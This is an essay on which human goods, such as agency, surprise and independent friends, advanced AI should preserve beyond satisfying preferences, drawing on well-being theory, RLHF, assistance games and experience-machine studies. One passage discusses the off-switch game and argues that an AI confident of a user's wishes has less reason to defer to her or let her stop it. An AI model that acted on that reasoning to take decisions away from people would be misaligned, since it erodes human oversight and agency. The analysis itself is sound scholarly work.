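# Which human goods advanced AI should preserve beyond satisfying preferences

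## Preferences, satisfaction and the goods they may leave out

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Much of this work relies in practice on preferences. Developers ask people which of two answers they like better, then train the system to give more answers like the ones people picked. Philosophers have disagreed for much longer about whether a person's life goes well because she gets what she wants, or whether some things are good for her regardless. Both bear on what an AI that serves people extremely well should preserve in their lives beyond satisfying their preferences.

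Suppose Ana has a very capable AI assistant. It finds projects that suit her and does the tedious parts. It has learned which friends leave her in a good mood and fills her evenings with them. When none of them is free, it provides an artificial companion whose conversation she likes even more. Whenever it asks whether she is happy, she says yes and means it. She has not made a hard decision in two years. Nothing in her week is unexpected, and nobody in it would tell her something she would rather not hear. Many people will feel that something is missing from this life, but it is harder to say what, and harder still to say why it should matter if Ana does not miss it.

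### Three senses of satisfaction

Saying that someone is satisfied can mean several things. A preference is a person's ranking of one state of affairs over another, whether it shows in her choices, in what she says, or only on reflection. Suppose Ana wants her old friend Tomas to come to dinner because he misses her. He comes, and she has a lovely evening, but her AI assistant got him there by paying off one of his debts. Ana feels satisfaction, the experience of being pleased, but she lacks preference satisfaction, which is the world being as she prefers it, because Tomas did not come of his own accord. Now suppose Tomas has also been spreading lies about her for years, and she would not have wanted him in the house had she known. Her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and able to reflect, would favour an evening without Tomas even if he had come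 freely.

People can feel pleased without getting what they want. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagined a person who strongly wants not to be deceived, is deceived, and never finds out. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) sets out the standard account, on which a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, even if the person feels nothing. In another of Parfit's examples, I meet a stranger once who has an apparently fatal illness, and I very much want the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but I never hear of it. My preference has been fulfilled, but Parfit found it implausible that my life has gone better, and he thought a more promising theory would count only desires about one's own life.

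Idealising preferences is attractive because it can discount desires that rest on ignorance. In Heathwood's example, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he would probably stop wanting it. But the better-informed self may also want things that do the actual person no good. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, pointed out that someone with a fully educated palate might crave caviar, and that giving caviar to someone without that palate is no favour.

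### What makes a life go well

Philosophers usually follow Parfit in sorting theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. This fits the thought that nothing can benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. By this measure, Ana is doing very well. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences she likes, though nothing she seems to do is real.

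Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, the view owes its current dominance to welfare economics, because pleasure is hard to measure while choices can be observed. The simplest versions add up every fulfilled desire. Parfit objected with a case in which someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, and guarantees you a free supply for life. The drug adds a strong, fulfilled desire every day, yet it is hard to believe you are better off. Parfit preferred to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about some large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, even once they were addicted. This restriction matters for any system that can create desires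 as well as satisfy them.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bads include being deceived or manipulated, and losing one's liberty or dignity. Critics call such lists elitist. The encyclopedia entry includes two replies. One is a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. The other is that the list can include autonomy, and that believing something is good for a person does not by itself give anyone permission to impose it on her.

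These theories agree about many ordinary cases but explain them differently. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for Ana because she does not want to be deceived. An objective list theorist thinks people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them. Heathwood argues that the desire theorist can explain why friendship and knowledge look like universal goods, since nearly everybody wants them. If someone truly has no interest in them, Heathwood finds the claim that they do that person no good at least as plausible as the claim that they do some.

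Separating the theories therefore requires looking at people who do not want what is supposedly good for them. The standard example is John Rawls's gifted mathematician, who knows all the alternatives and still wants to spend life counting blades of grass. Such people are rare, but Parfit did not think their rarity was an adequate defence of desire theories. Ana is a more ordinary case. She could gradually stop wanting to decide things for herself simply because the help was good.

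Another distinction bears on what Ana may have lost. Things with final value are worth having for their own sake, while things with instrumental value are worth having for what they bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* entry illustrates the difference with a series of "why?" questions. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they have what they need, and that may be good because it pleases them. Eventually the answers reach something that "just is" good. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (2012) warns against confusing this distinction with another, between things whose goodness lies in themselves and things that get their goodness from elsewhere. The first distinction, between ends and means, matters most for Ana.

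In an example from Heathwood, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing. The snow falls, but she has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good. Suppose Ana wanted to make her own decisions only because that was the best way to get good results. Once the assistant gets better results, her wish to decide is like the skier's wish for snow, and she loses nothing by giving it up. But if deciding for herself was also valuable in itself, she loses that value, however good the results are. A good's current usefulness is therefore not enough reason to preserve it, because a sufficiently capable AI may find another way to achieve whatever the good was useful for.

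### How preferences enter the training of AI assistants

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model, a program that continues text, until it can follow a user's questions. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to train a preference model (Lambert calls it a reward model) that gives every answer a single number. In the last step, the assistant produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to score higher.

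The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, this comes to 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices people actually made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so the scores change most when the model gave the person's choice a low probability.

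The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so 12 and 11 give the same 73% as −5 and −6. The scale has no meaningful zero, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes good for anyone. Lambert similarly notes that the answer people chose is often incorrect. They preferred it to the alternative they were shown, and both may have been wrong.

Small differences can also grow in the last step. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that when training pushes hard towards high scores, a slight gap between two answers' scores can move a lot of probability from one to the other. In the standard formula, the odds between the answers change by a factor of e^(β × gap), where β sets how hard the training pushes. A gap of 0.1 means people are almost evenly split, 52.5% to 47.5%. If β is 30, the factor is e^3, or about 20, so an assistant that began by giving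 the two answers equally often would end up giving the slightly more popular one about twenty times as often as the other.

The data therefore record which of two answers someone liked better when reading them. That person is often a paid annotator, not the person who will live with the advice. Some early projects asked annotators to grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers reduced the grades to a binary signal before training. The data also leave out the reasons for the choice. When the user does the rating, a thumbs-up mostly records felt satisfaction. It doesn't record whether Ana would approve of the answer in a year, or what she would have managed without it. Choices are also an imperfect guide to what people want. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites work in which about half the participants in two decision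 experiments chose in ways that do not fit standard models of rational preference. It also notes that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances.

Some of this is a limit of the data, not of preferences themselves. The Bradley–Terry formula works for any two things a person can compare, so developers could in principle ask people to compare whole months spent with different assistants, or to rate advice again after living with its results. This would be slow and expensive, but the data would come closer to preferences about one's life as a whole, the kind Parfit thought should count.

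Current training also draws on sources other than human comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of written principles, and other developers write specifications of how their models should behave. Models also now generate synthetic data, which replaces some of the work of human annotators. Lambert reports that nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. Written principles could explicitly include a good such as agency, whether or not it shows up in people's ratings, but someone would have to decide which goods to include and defend that choice.

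### How the field understands values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out what alignment researchers mean by "values". The team, which includes researchers at Google Research and Google DeepMind, started from four heavily cited papers on training with human feedback. It collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and kept the 94 that treat values as a central concern. Two authors read each paper and filled in a questionnaire about it.

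They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles. Most treat values as measurable (90%) and use some form of utility maximisation (87%), which means training the system to make a single score as high as possible. 91% don't state whose values the system should follow. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues begin with a similar complaint, that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely.

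The sample was likely to favour preferences because it was drawn from papers citing four starting papers, all of which helped to establish training on human preferences. Pairs of readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper starts from preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time on whether it treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat them as fixed is not very reliable.

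Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has taken on a theory of value from economics, mostly without saying so. They connect this with what Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, in a critique, call the preferentist approach, the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that developers should align AI with preferences. The count shows that the field uses preferences as a working substitute for values. It is weaker evidence about what researchers believe, because they can train a model on preferences without thinking that preferences adequately represent values. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, one of the four starting points, states that its method aligns the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's labelers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

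### Agency, surprise and independent others

Three goods are useful for testing whether preferences leave something out. Agency is a person's power to direct her own life through her own judgments and actions. Surprise covers events she did not foresee, especially welcome ones. An independent other is someone with their own mind and purposes, who was not made to suit her and can refuse her.

Freedom, "adventure and novelty", and love and friendship all appear in one of the most comprehensive lists of things that might be good in themselves. The philosopher William Frankena drew it up, and the encyclopedia entry on intrinsic value reproduces it. The list also includes health, knowledge, beauty and much else, but these three are singled out here because good service can destroy them. If the assistant cures Ana's illness, her health is no worse for having come from a machine. But if it makes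 a decision for her, the decision is no longer hers. An evening she specified in every detail will not surprise her, and a companion that a company built to enjoy spending time with her could not have found her dull.

These goods are also hard to detect from ratings, because each depends partly on things that did not happen: the other choice Ana could have made, the evening that could have gone differently, the invitation her friend could have turned down. Two weeks could feel the same to Ana and earn the same approval even if they differed in what else could have happened.

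A defender of preferences can fairly reply that Ana may well want these things. She can tell the assistant to leave the big decisions to her, plan fewer of her evenings and stop managing her friends, and an assistant that ignored her would be failing by the preferentist's own standard. In that case, the problem was a crude measurement of her preferences, and a better one would fix it. This reply applies unless Ana, knowing everything relevant and having had time to think, would still choose the week as it is. A desire theorist must then accept that she has lost nothing that was good for her, while an objective list theorist can still say that she has.

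## The view that satisfying preferences is enough

Preferentists hold that nobody needs to draw up a list of goods for AI to protect. People already care about agency, surprise and independent friends, so an AI that worked out their preferences properly and acted on them would protect these goods anyway.

### Wanting the real thing

People often care how things come about, as Ana did when she wanted Tomas to come to dinner of his own accord. A preference can cover a whole course of events, including who did what and why. A woman who wants to run a marathon doesn't get what she wants from a lift to the finish line. Similarly, if Ana values her own effort, she would rather write a book than have an identical one turn up on her desk, and an assistant that writes it for her has not given her what she wanted.

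Most people who would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine want to do things, not just to have the feeling of doing them. A preferentist can therefore also explain their refusal without claiming that reality is good for people who don't care about it. Similarly, a lonely person who wanted a friend and got an artificial companion still has an unsatisfied preference for a friend, so this is not a case of preference satisfaction going wrong.

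Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes another attraction of tying a person's good to her motivations. If her good had no connection with anything that moves her, it would be hard to see why she should care about it. For example, if a man who has always liked predictable weeks is told that surprise is good for him, he may reasonably ask what that has to do with him.

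### Respecting what other people want

We also have a moral reason to attend to preferences, whichever theory of well-being is right. Clippy, a stock character in writing on AI risk, wants only to make paperclips and would use human bodies as raw material. In the essay *Being Nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a decent person differs from Clippy in being nice, which involves giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. Having better taste in outcomes is not enough, because an agent that wanted to fill the universe with the most efficient possible pleasure would also have a use for everyone's atoms. If aliens do not want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even if one thinks little of how they live.

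Carlsmith then imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips. They spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their garages. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but by ordinary liberal standards it is none of their business. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do within their own sphere "meddling preferences", and jokes about a utilitarian who has checked Jim's pleasure levels and found that Mozart would do more for him than watching trashy television in a drunken haze. An AI that arranged surprises or difficult friends for people who had not asked for them would be meddling in the same way, with far more power than a neighbour has.

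I think this is a good argument against interfering with Jim, but it does not establish preferentism. A friend can believe that Jim is wasting his evenings and still leave him to it. The claim that satisfying Jim's preferences is enough also requires the premise that there is nothing else to want for his sake, and the essay does not include that premise. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, on which an agent would act only on what everyone else wants, partly because some of those people are sadists. Carlsmith also grants that a society could respect property, law and democratic procedure while love, joy and beauty disappeared from it. Preserving those goods would take agents who care about them and have enough power to act.

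### An AI that does not know what people want

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The uncertainty is the most important part of the design because it gives the machine a reason to ask people what they want and to let them stop it, which a machine sure of its objective would lack.

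The formal version is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game between a human and a robot who act in the same world. At each step both choose an action, and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, which it updates by watching what the human does. A rule gives the probability of each next state, and the players try to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. Because the reward is always the human's, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning learns to fetch her coffee and does not start wanting coffee itself. Both players also gain when the robot's guess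 about θ improves, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though nobody wrote teaching or learning into their goals.

The reward depends on the two players' actions as well as the state of the world. It can therefore be high when Ana does something herself and zero when the assistant does it for her, even if the result is identical.

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant for help with a letter in Portuguese to her aunt. She may want the letter written for her or want to learn to write it herself. Based on past requests, the assistant estimates a 70% chance that she wants it written for her. The numbers below are invented. Asking Ana which she wants subtracts one point because it interrupts her.

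| Assistant's choice | Value if she wants it done | Value if she wants to learn | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the letter | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0 |
| Teach her to write it | 2 | 10 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 |
| Ask, then do what she says | 10 − 1 | 10 − 1 | 9.0 |

The assistant should ask Ana which she wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an assistant should ask only if the expected value of acting on the answer, minus the burden of asking and answering, is higher than the value of acting now. If p is the probability that Ana wants the letter done, writing it is worth 10p, teaching her is worth 10 − 8p, and asking is worth 9. Asking is best when p is between 12.5% and 90%, and above 90% the assistant should just write the letter.

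The result also depends on how accurate Ana's answers are. If she says what she really wants only 80% of the time, perhaps because she is tired and says "just do it", asking is worth about 7.3, barely more than writing the letter straight away.

Whether the assistant should ask first also depends on how easily the user can correct it afterwards. Suppose it writes the letter, and Ana can then say that she wanted to try it herself and start afresh, losing 2 of the 10 points. Acting first is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, which is better than asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise found that when users could easily correct an answer, a question often added nothing. But if seeing the finished letter spoils the exercise, so that Ana gets only 3 points from starting afresh, acting first is worth 7.9 and the assistant should ask. Things people want to do or find out for themselves are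 often like this, because people can't choose to forget a solution they have seen.

Assistants can apply this rule with some success. On a test of planning household tasks to suit a user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues got a language model to satisfy 56–59% of preferences. A model that others had trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, and their model asked about a fifth as many questions. Their model also scored about 6 points higher than a version that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less as they reasoned more. Another language model played the user, so the results are weaker evidence of how real people would answer. OpenAI gives its assistants an informal version of the rule, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces. They should weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the burden of asking, and usually attempt the task unless a mistake would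 do too much harm, as when a text meant for a spouse goes to an ex.

Uncertainty is also a reason to let people say no. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modeled a robot with three options: carry out a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human stop it. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the human can tell which case it is, she will stop the plan only when it is bad, so letting her decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

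But the robot waits only because her decision gives it information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain about what the human wants will defer only if she never chooses wrongly. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. A very capable assistant that has known Ana for years may be nearly sure what she wants, and right that she makes more mistakes than it does. It then has less reason to leave decisions to her, unless she also wants to make them herself and the assistant takes that into account.

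The theory allows the assistant to count it, but designers can leave it out. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved an assistance game at large scale for the first time. Their assistant works in a version of the building game Minecraft, where it helps a player build a house from a plan that only the player can see. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. With a simulated player, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80% and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Human participants also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

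In that game, a correct block earns one point no matter who places it. Many people play Minecraft because they like placing blocks, and for them the 42 saved actions are partly a loss. The assistant could not have learned that a player likes placing blocks, because every goal it considered was an arrangement of blocks. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the player does. An AI can learn that someone wants to do things herself only if its designers included that among the things a person might want.

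### What people would want if they knew more

Behaviour is a poor guide when people are misinformed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but would not help him. The philosopher Peter Railton had already offered a general answer in 1986, when he identified a person's good with what that person would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and reasoned without error.

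On Railton's account, what is good for a person is what their fully informed self would want them to want. This deals with Griffin's caviar example because the informed self acts as an adviser, who can love caviar and still recommend fish and chips to someone who would not enjoy caviar.

Griffin's account also starts from informed desires, but it fits less well with preferentism. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Griffin holds that desires should be judged by what is good, so it is reasonable to want only what is worth wanting. If information matters because it lets people see what is worth having, then those things were worth having before people wanted them, which is close to what an objective list theorist believes.

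Yudkowsky applied idealisation to a very powerful AI, whose first task would be to work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". The third condition matters if, for example, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that he is protecting others, but he really hates Steve, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as part of what Fred wants. The fourth condition matters because people form their values in company, so the AI should not extrapolate who each of us would become alone in a padded cell.

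Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to be unreliable and proposed three measures of how far to trust it. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He thinks the AI should do less as these grow, and should become reluctant to promote things well before it becomes reluctant to prevent their loss. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but a poor one to fill people's lives with it. A preferentist could say the same about surprise, even if nobody can yet explain what it is good for.

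Yudkowsky also argues against writing a list of goods into an AI, because love, fun and self-reliance already enter through the minds of the people who care about them. A programmer who wrote down ten principles would lose everything left out, and might end up with robots that keep people safe without regard for their liberty. This is a fair point against short lists by fallible programmers, but it does not show that the goods matter only because people want them. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws the same distinction, saying that philosophers' theories of an ideal adviser are meant to describe what is good, while CEV is a method for approximating it.

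### Which informed self?

All of this assumes that there is something definite a person would want if she were fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this idea is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know each from the inside. If it lived them one after the other, the first would change how it experienced the second, as a great meal tastes different to someone who has eaten a hundred of them. If it forgot each life before starting the next, it would have to recover all the memories at the end and judge them together, and there may be no single way to do that. An adviser used to perfection might also look at an ordinary human life and conclude that the person was better off dead.

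Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, objects that choosing a life often means choosing what to value. Norlin (1995), in a review, contrasts this with choosing ice cream. Someone can try licorice and peach and stay the same person, but to appreciate both a life of close attention to others and one of cheerful obtuseness, they would have to be a different kind of person each time. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no character of its own from which to choose. Rosati also doubts that the adviser's wishes would have any authority. A tactless woman with little empathy has no obvious reason to care what a more empathetic version of herself would want for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of her would pick.

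Ana's case has this form. One informed version of Ana knows how restful it is to have everything arranged for her, and has come to find decisions tiresome. Another knows the satisfaction of getting through a bad year on her own judgment, and would find the arranged life stifling. More facts will not settle which version should advise Ana as she is now.

Preferentists have several replies. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information. If "informed" means knowing everything the person herself is capable of knowing, the adviser is still recognisably her, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such a view. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's further complaint that the account ties people to their current motivations and so cannot help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts a person's ideals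 among her motivations. If Ana likes being looked after but wishes she were more self-reliant, that wish is also one of her motivations.

A LessWrong reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, argues that the adviser need not live the lives, because it can study a model of them and judge them by the person's present values. Knowing that an addict would badly want heroin gives nobody a reason to supply it. Judging by present values works well for heroin because nearly everyone's present values condemn addiction, but it works less well for Ana if her values have already shifted towards comfort, since they are then part of what is in dispute.

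I think the best reply is to accept that a person's informed selves will sometimes disagree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide when extrapolating their preferences gave no clear answer. If there is no fact about which life an informed Ana would choose, an AI that picks one for her is not following her preferences. It should leave the choice to her, which protects much of her agency. But if every informed version of her would choose the arranged life, this reply gives the assistant no reason to hold back from arranging it.

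### Wanting only what one can have

People also adjust their wants to their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called wants shaped in this way adaptive preferences, and asked why satisfying wants should be the test of a good society when a lack of options may have produced them. Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who lacked reliable clean water and did not complain about it until a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation.

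An AI that only satisfied these women's preferences would have left their situation roughly unchanged. Preferences can also adapt to comfortable circumstances. Someone whose only companions are agreeable may stop wanting any other kind, and in this case the AI that serves her may itself have caused the change.

Preferentists first point out that the women in Nussbaum's example began to demand clean water and electricity from local officials once they learned that their situation was not inevitable. Their earlier contentment had depended on what they believed was possible, and idealised preferences leave out wants that depend on such beliefs. Elster suggested a similar test. If a preference reverses when the options widen and reverses again when they narrow, it probably depends on the options rather than on anything the person has learned.

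Preferentists can add that adaptation is often good. A climber who loses a leg and comes to love sailing has not deceived herself, and it would be insulting to treat her love of sailing as a symptom of her loss. Elster himself distinguished the fox from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less. Anyone who dismisses a preference as adaptive needs a way to tell these cases apart, and it is natural to look to the person's own considered view of how she came to have the preference.

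I find these replies convincing when the distortion comes from false beliefs or missing options, but they are weaker when a person has never had the chance to develop a taste. Ana may know every fact about difficult friendships and still feel nothing for them. A preferentist could require that she try such friendships for long enough to come to care about them. But she would then be a somewhat different person, which again raises Rosati's question of why that person's wishes should bind the present Ana. Idealising Ana's preferences enough to remove the adaptation may therefore produce a result that is no longer what she wants.

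### What a preferentist must concede

Suppose someone has made her own decisions for years, has lived with surprises, and has had friends who could and did refuse her, so she knows what each is like. Nobody has manipulated her, she is neither exhausted nor afraid, and after long reflection she wants none of the three. Every reasonable way of idealising her preferences leaves this one unchanged.

Preferentists must accept that her life is no worse for lacking these goods, which goes further than saying that nobody should interfere with her. A friend would have nothing to regret on her behalf, and an assistant that sacrificed her time or comfort to preserve her agency would, other things being equal, make her life worse. If she wants help removing the last unpredictable events from her week, the assistant has a reason to give it. Preferentists also cannot insist that she must be missing some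 information without saying what it is. If they define "informed" so that nobody who rejects friendship can qualify, they have built an objective list of goods into the definition.

The preferentist does not have to concede that an AI should treat many people this way. The AI can rarely be sure that someone meets all these conditions, and an ability she loses may be hard to get back. Suppose keeping the ability makes her 1 point worse off, while losing it would make her 50 points worse off if she changed her mind. A 5% chance that she changes her mind is enough reason to keep it, since the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. A 1% chance is not, since the expected loss is only 0.5 points. Her old friends may also want her to remain someone they can argue with, and an AI that serves them too has to weigh that against her wish for quiet.

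These reasons no longer apply if everyone becomes like her. That could lead to the kind of world Carlsmith describes, in which nobody violates anyone's rights and love has disappeared. People alive now can prefer that this never happen. A preferentist can count that preference as long as someone holds it, but cannot say that the people in that world would be missing anything.

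## The view that some goods count whether or not they are wanted

Objective list theorists think that people in a world without love would lack something good even if none of them wanted love. They have to explain which goods count whether or not people want them, and how anyone could know. Many philosophers approach these questions through Nozick's experience machine.

### The experience machine

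Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who can stimulate a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks two years of experiences from a library, then comes out briefly to pick the next two. While she is inside, she doesn't know that none of it is happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick expected most readers to refuse such a life.

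Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine confines them to a world that people made, where they have no contact with any deeper reality.

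Nozick then imagined adding a "transformation machine", which could first make the user brave and kind, and a "result machine", which could bring about in the real world whatever she would have achieved herself. He still found these machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. Ana's assistant is closer to the result machine than to the experience machine, since her projects do get finished in the real world.

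In Nozick's second version of the experience machine, from 1989, the user plugs in for life. He allowed for a random device that makes the experiences unpredictable, and for a shared tank in which everyone has a matching piece of the same illusion. He thought the shared tank might be less objectionable, but still objectionable. A user could therefore have unpredictable experiences and real company and still lack what Nozick cared about most, which was exploring the actual world, responding to it and changing it.

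The experience machine is a challenge to hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that it is equally a challenge to any theory on which only a person's mental states can be good for her, including the view that her life goes well if she believes she is getting what she wants. It is also a reason not to make felt satisfaction the goal of an AI system, because a user inside the machine would rate the system highly.

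Philosophers usually think that standard desire theories avoid the experience machine objection, since most people want more than experiences. But a minority would like to plug in, and a desire theorist must say that those people would be better off in the machine. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) also questions whether desire theories avoid the objection so easily.

Nozick claimed that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it matters. Desire theorists cannot accept this claim. It goes further than objecting that the experience machine fails to give people what they desire, since that objection would still treat getting what one desires as the standard.

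The fact that most people would refuse does not prove this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people also value wealth, and it does not follow that anyone indifferent to wealth is making a mistake. The better argument is an inference to the best explanation: so many people care about reality because it is good for them. It fails if something else explains their refusal better.

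### Testing the intuition

The leading alternative explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard, 2010) tested this by reversing the scenario. Three groups of 24 American undergraduates imagined learning that they had been in a machine all along, and said whether they wanted to be unplugged. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to leave, compared with 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison.

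With groups this small, the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is virtual. A later chapter, De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as an explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was by quoting only the 13%, which comes from students who were choosing between a pleasant illusion and prison.

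Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that this design shifts status quo bias in the machine's favor rather than removing it, since the machine is now the familiar life. About half the students in the other two groups were willing to give up everything they knew for reality. This is some evidence that reality attracts people, although curiosity might also explain it.

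Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who were given Nozick's original case, 66 (84%) preferred reality to the machine. But about a third of those who refused the machine did not accept the terms of the story, for example because they worried it would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had asked readers to set aside.

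Weijers therefore wrote a cleaner case. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came in the machine. He must now choose one permanently. About 80 students judged which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 55% chose the machine.

That is about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version, and status quo bias could account for up to 24 of those points. Weijers (2018) breaks down the difference in the slides of a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Removing distractions from the story made a difference of 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself 12, and starting Boris half in and half out another 12. Only the last change targets the status quo directly, but choosing for a stranger may also weaken the pull of one's own present life.

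Rowland also objects that Boris's life in the machine was much more enjoyable, and someone can believe that reality is good for people but that a large amount of pleasure is better. Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

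The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris gave up nothing by living in reality. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for him, because a 1% chance that reality also matters is enough to break a tie. Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

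Weijers also looked at how much of reality's appeal comes from the people in it. Of 140 American online workers who considered a permanent place in a machine, 58% declined. Another 101 people read a version in which all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. They would never meet these people again whatever they chose, though the machine would supply enhanced versions of them. Only 32% of this group declined.

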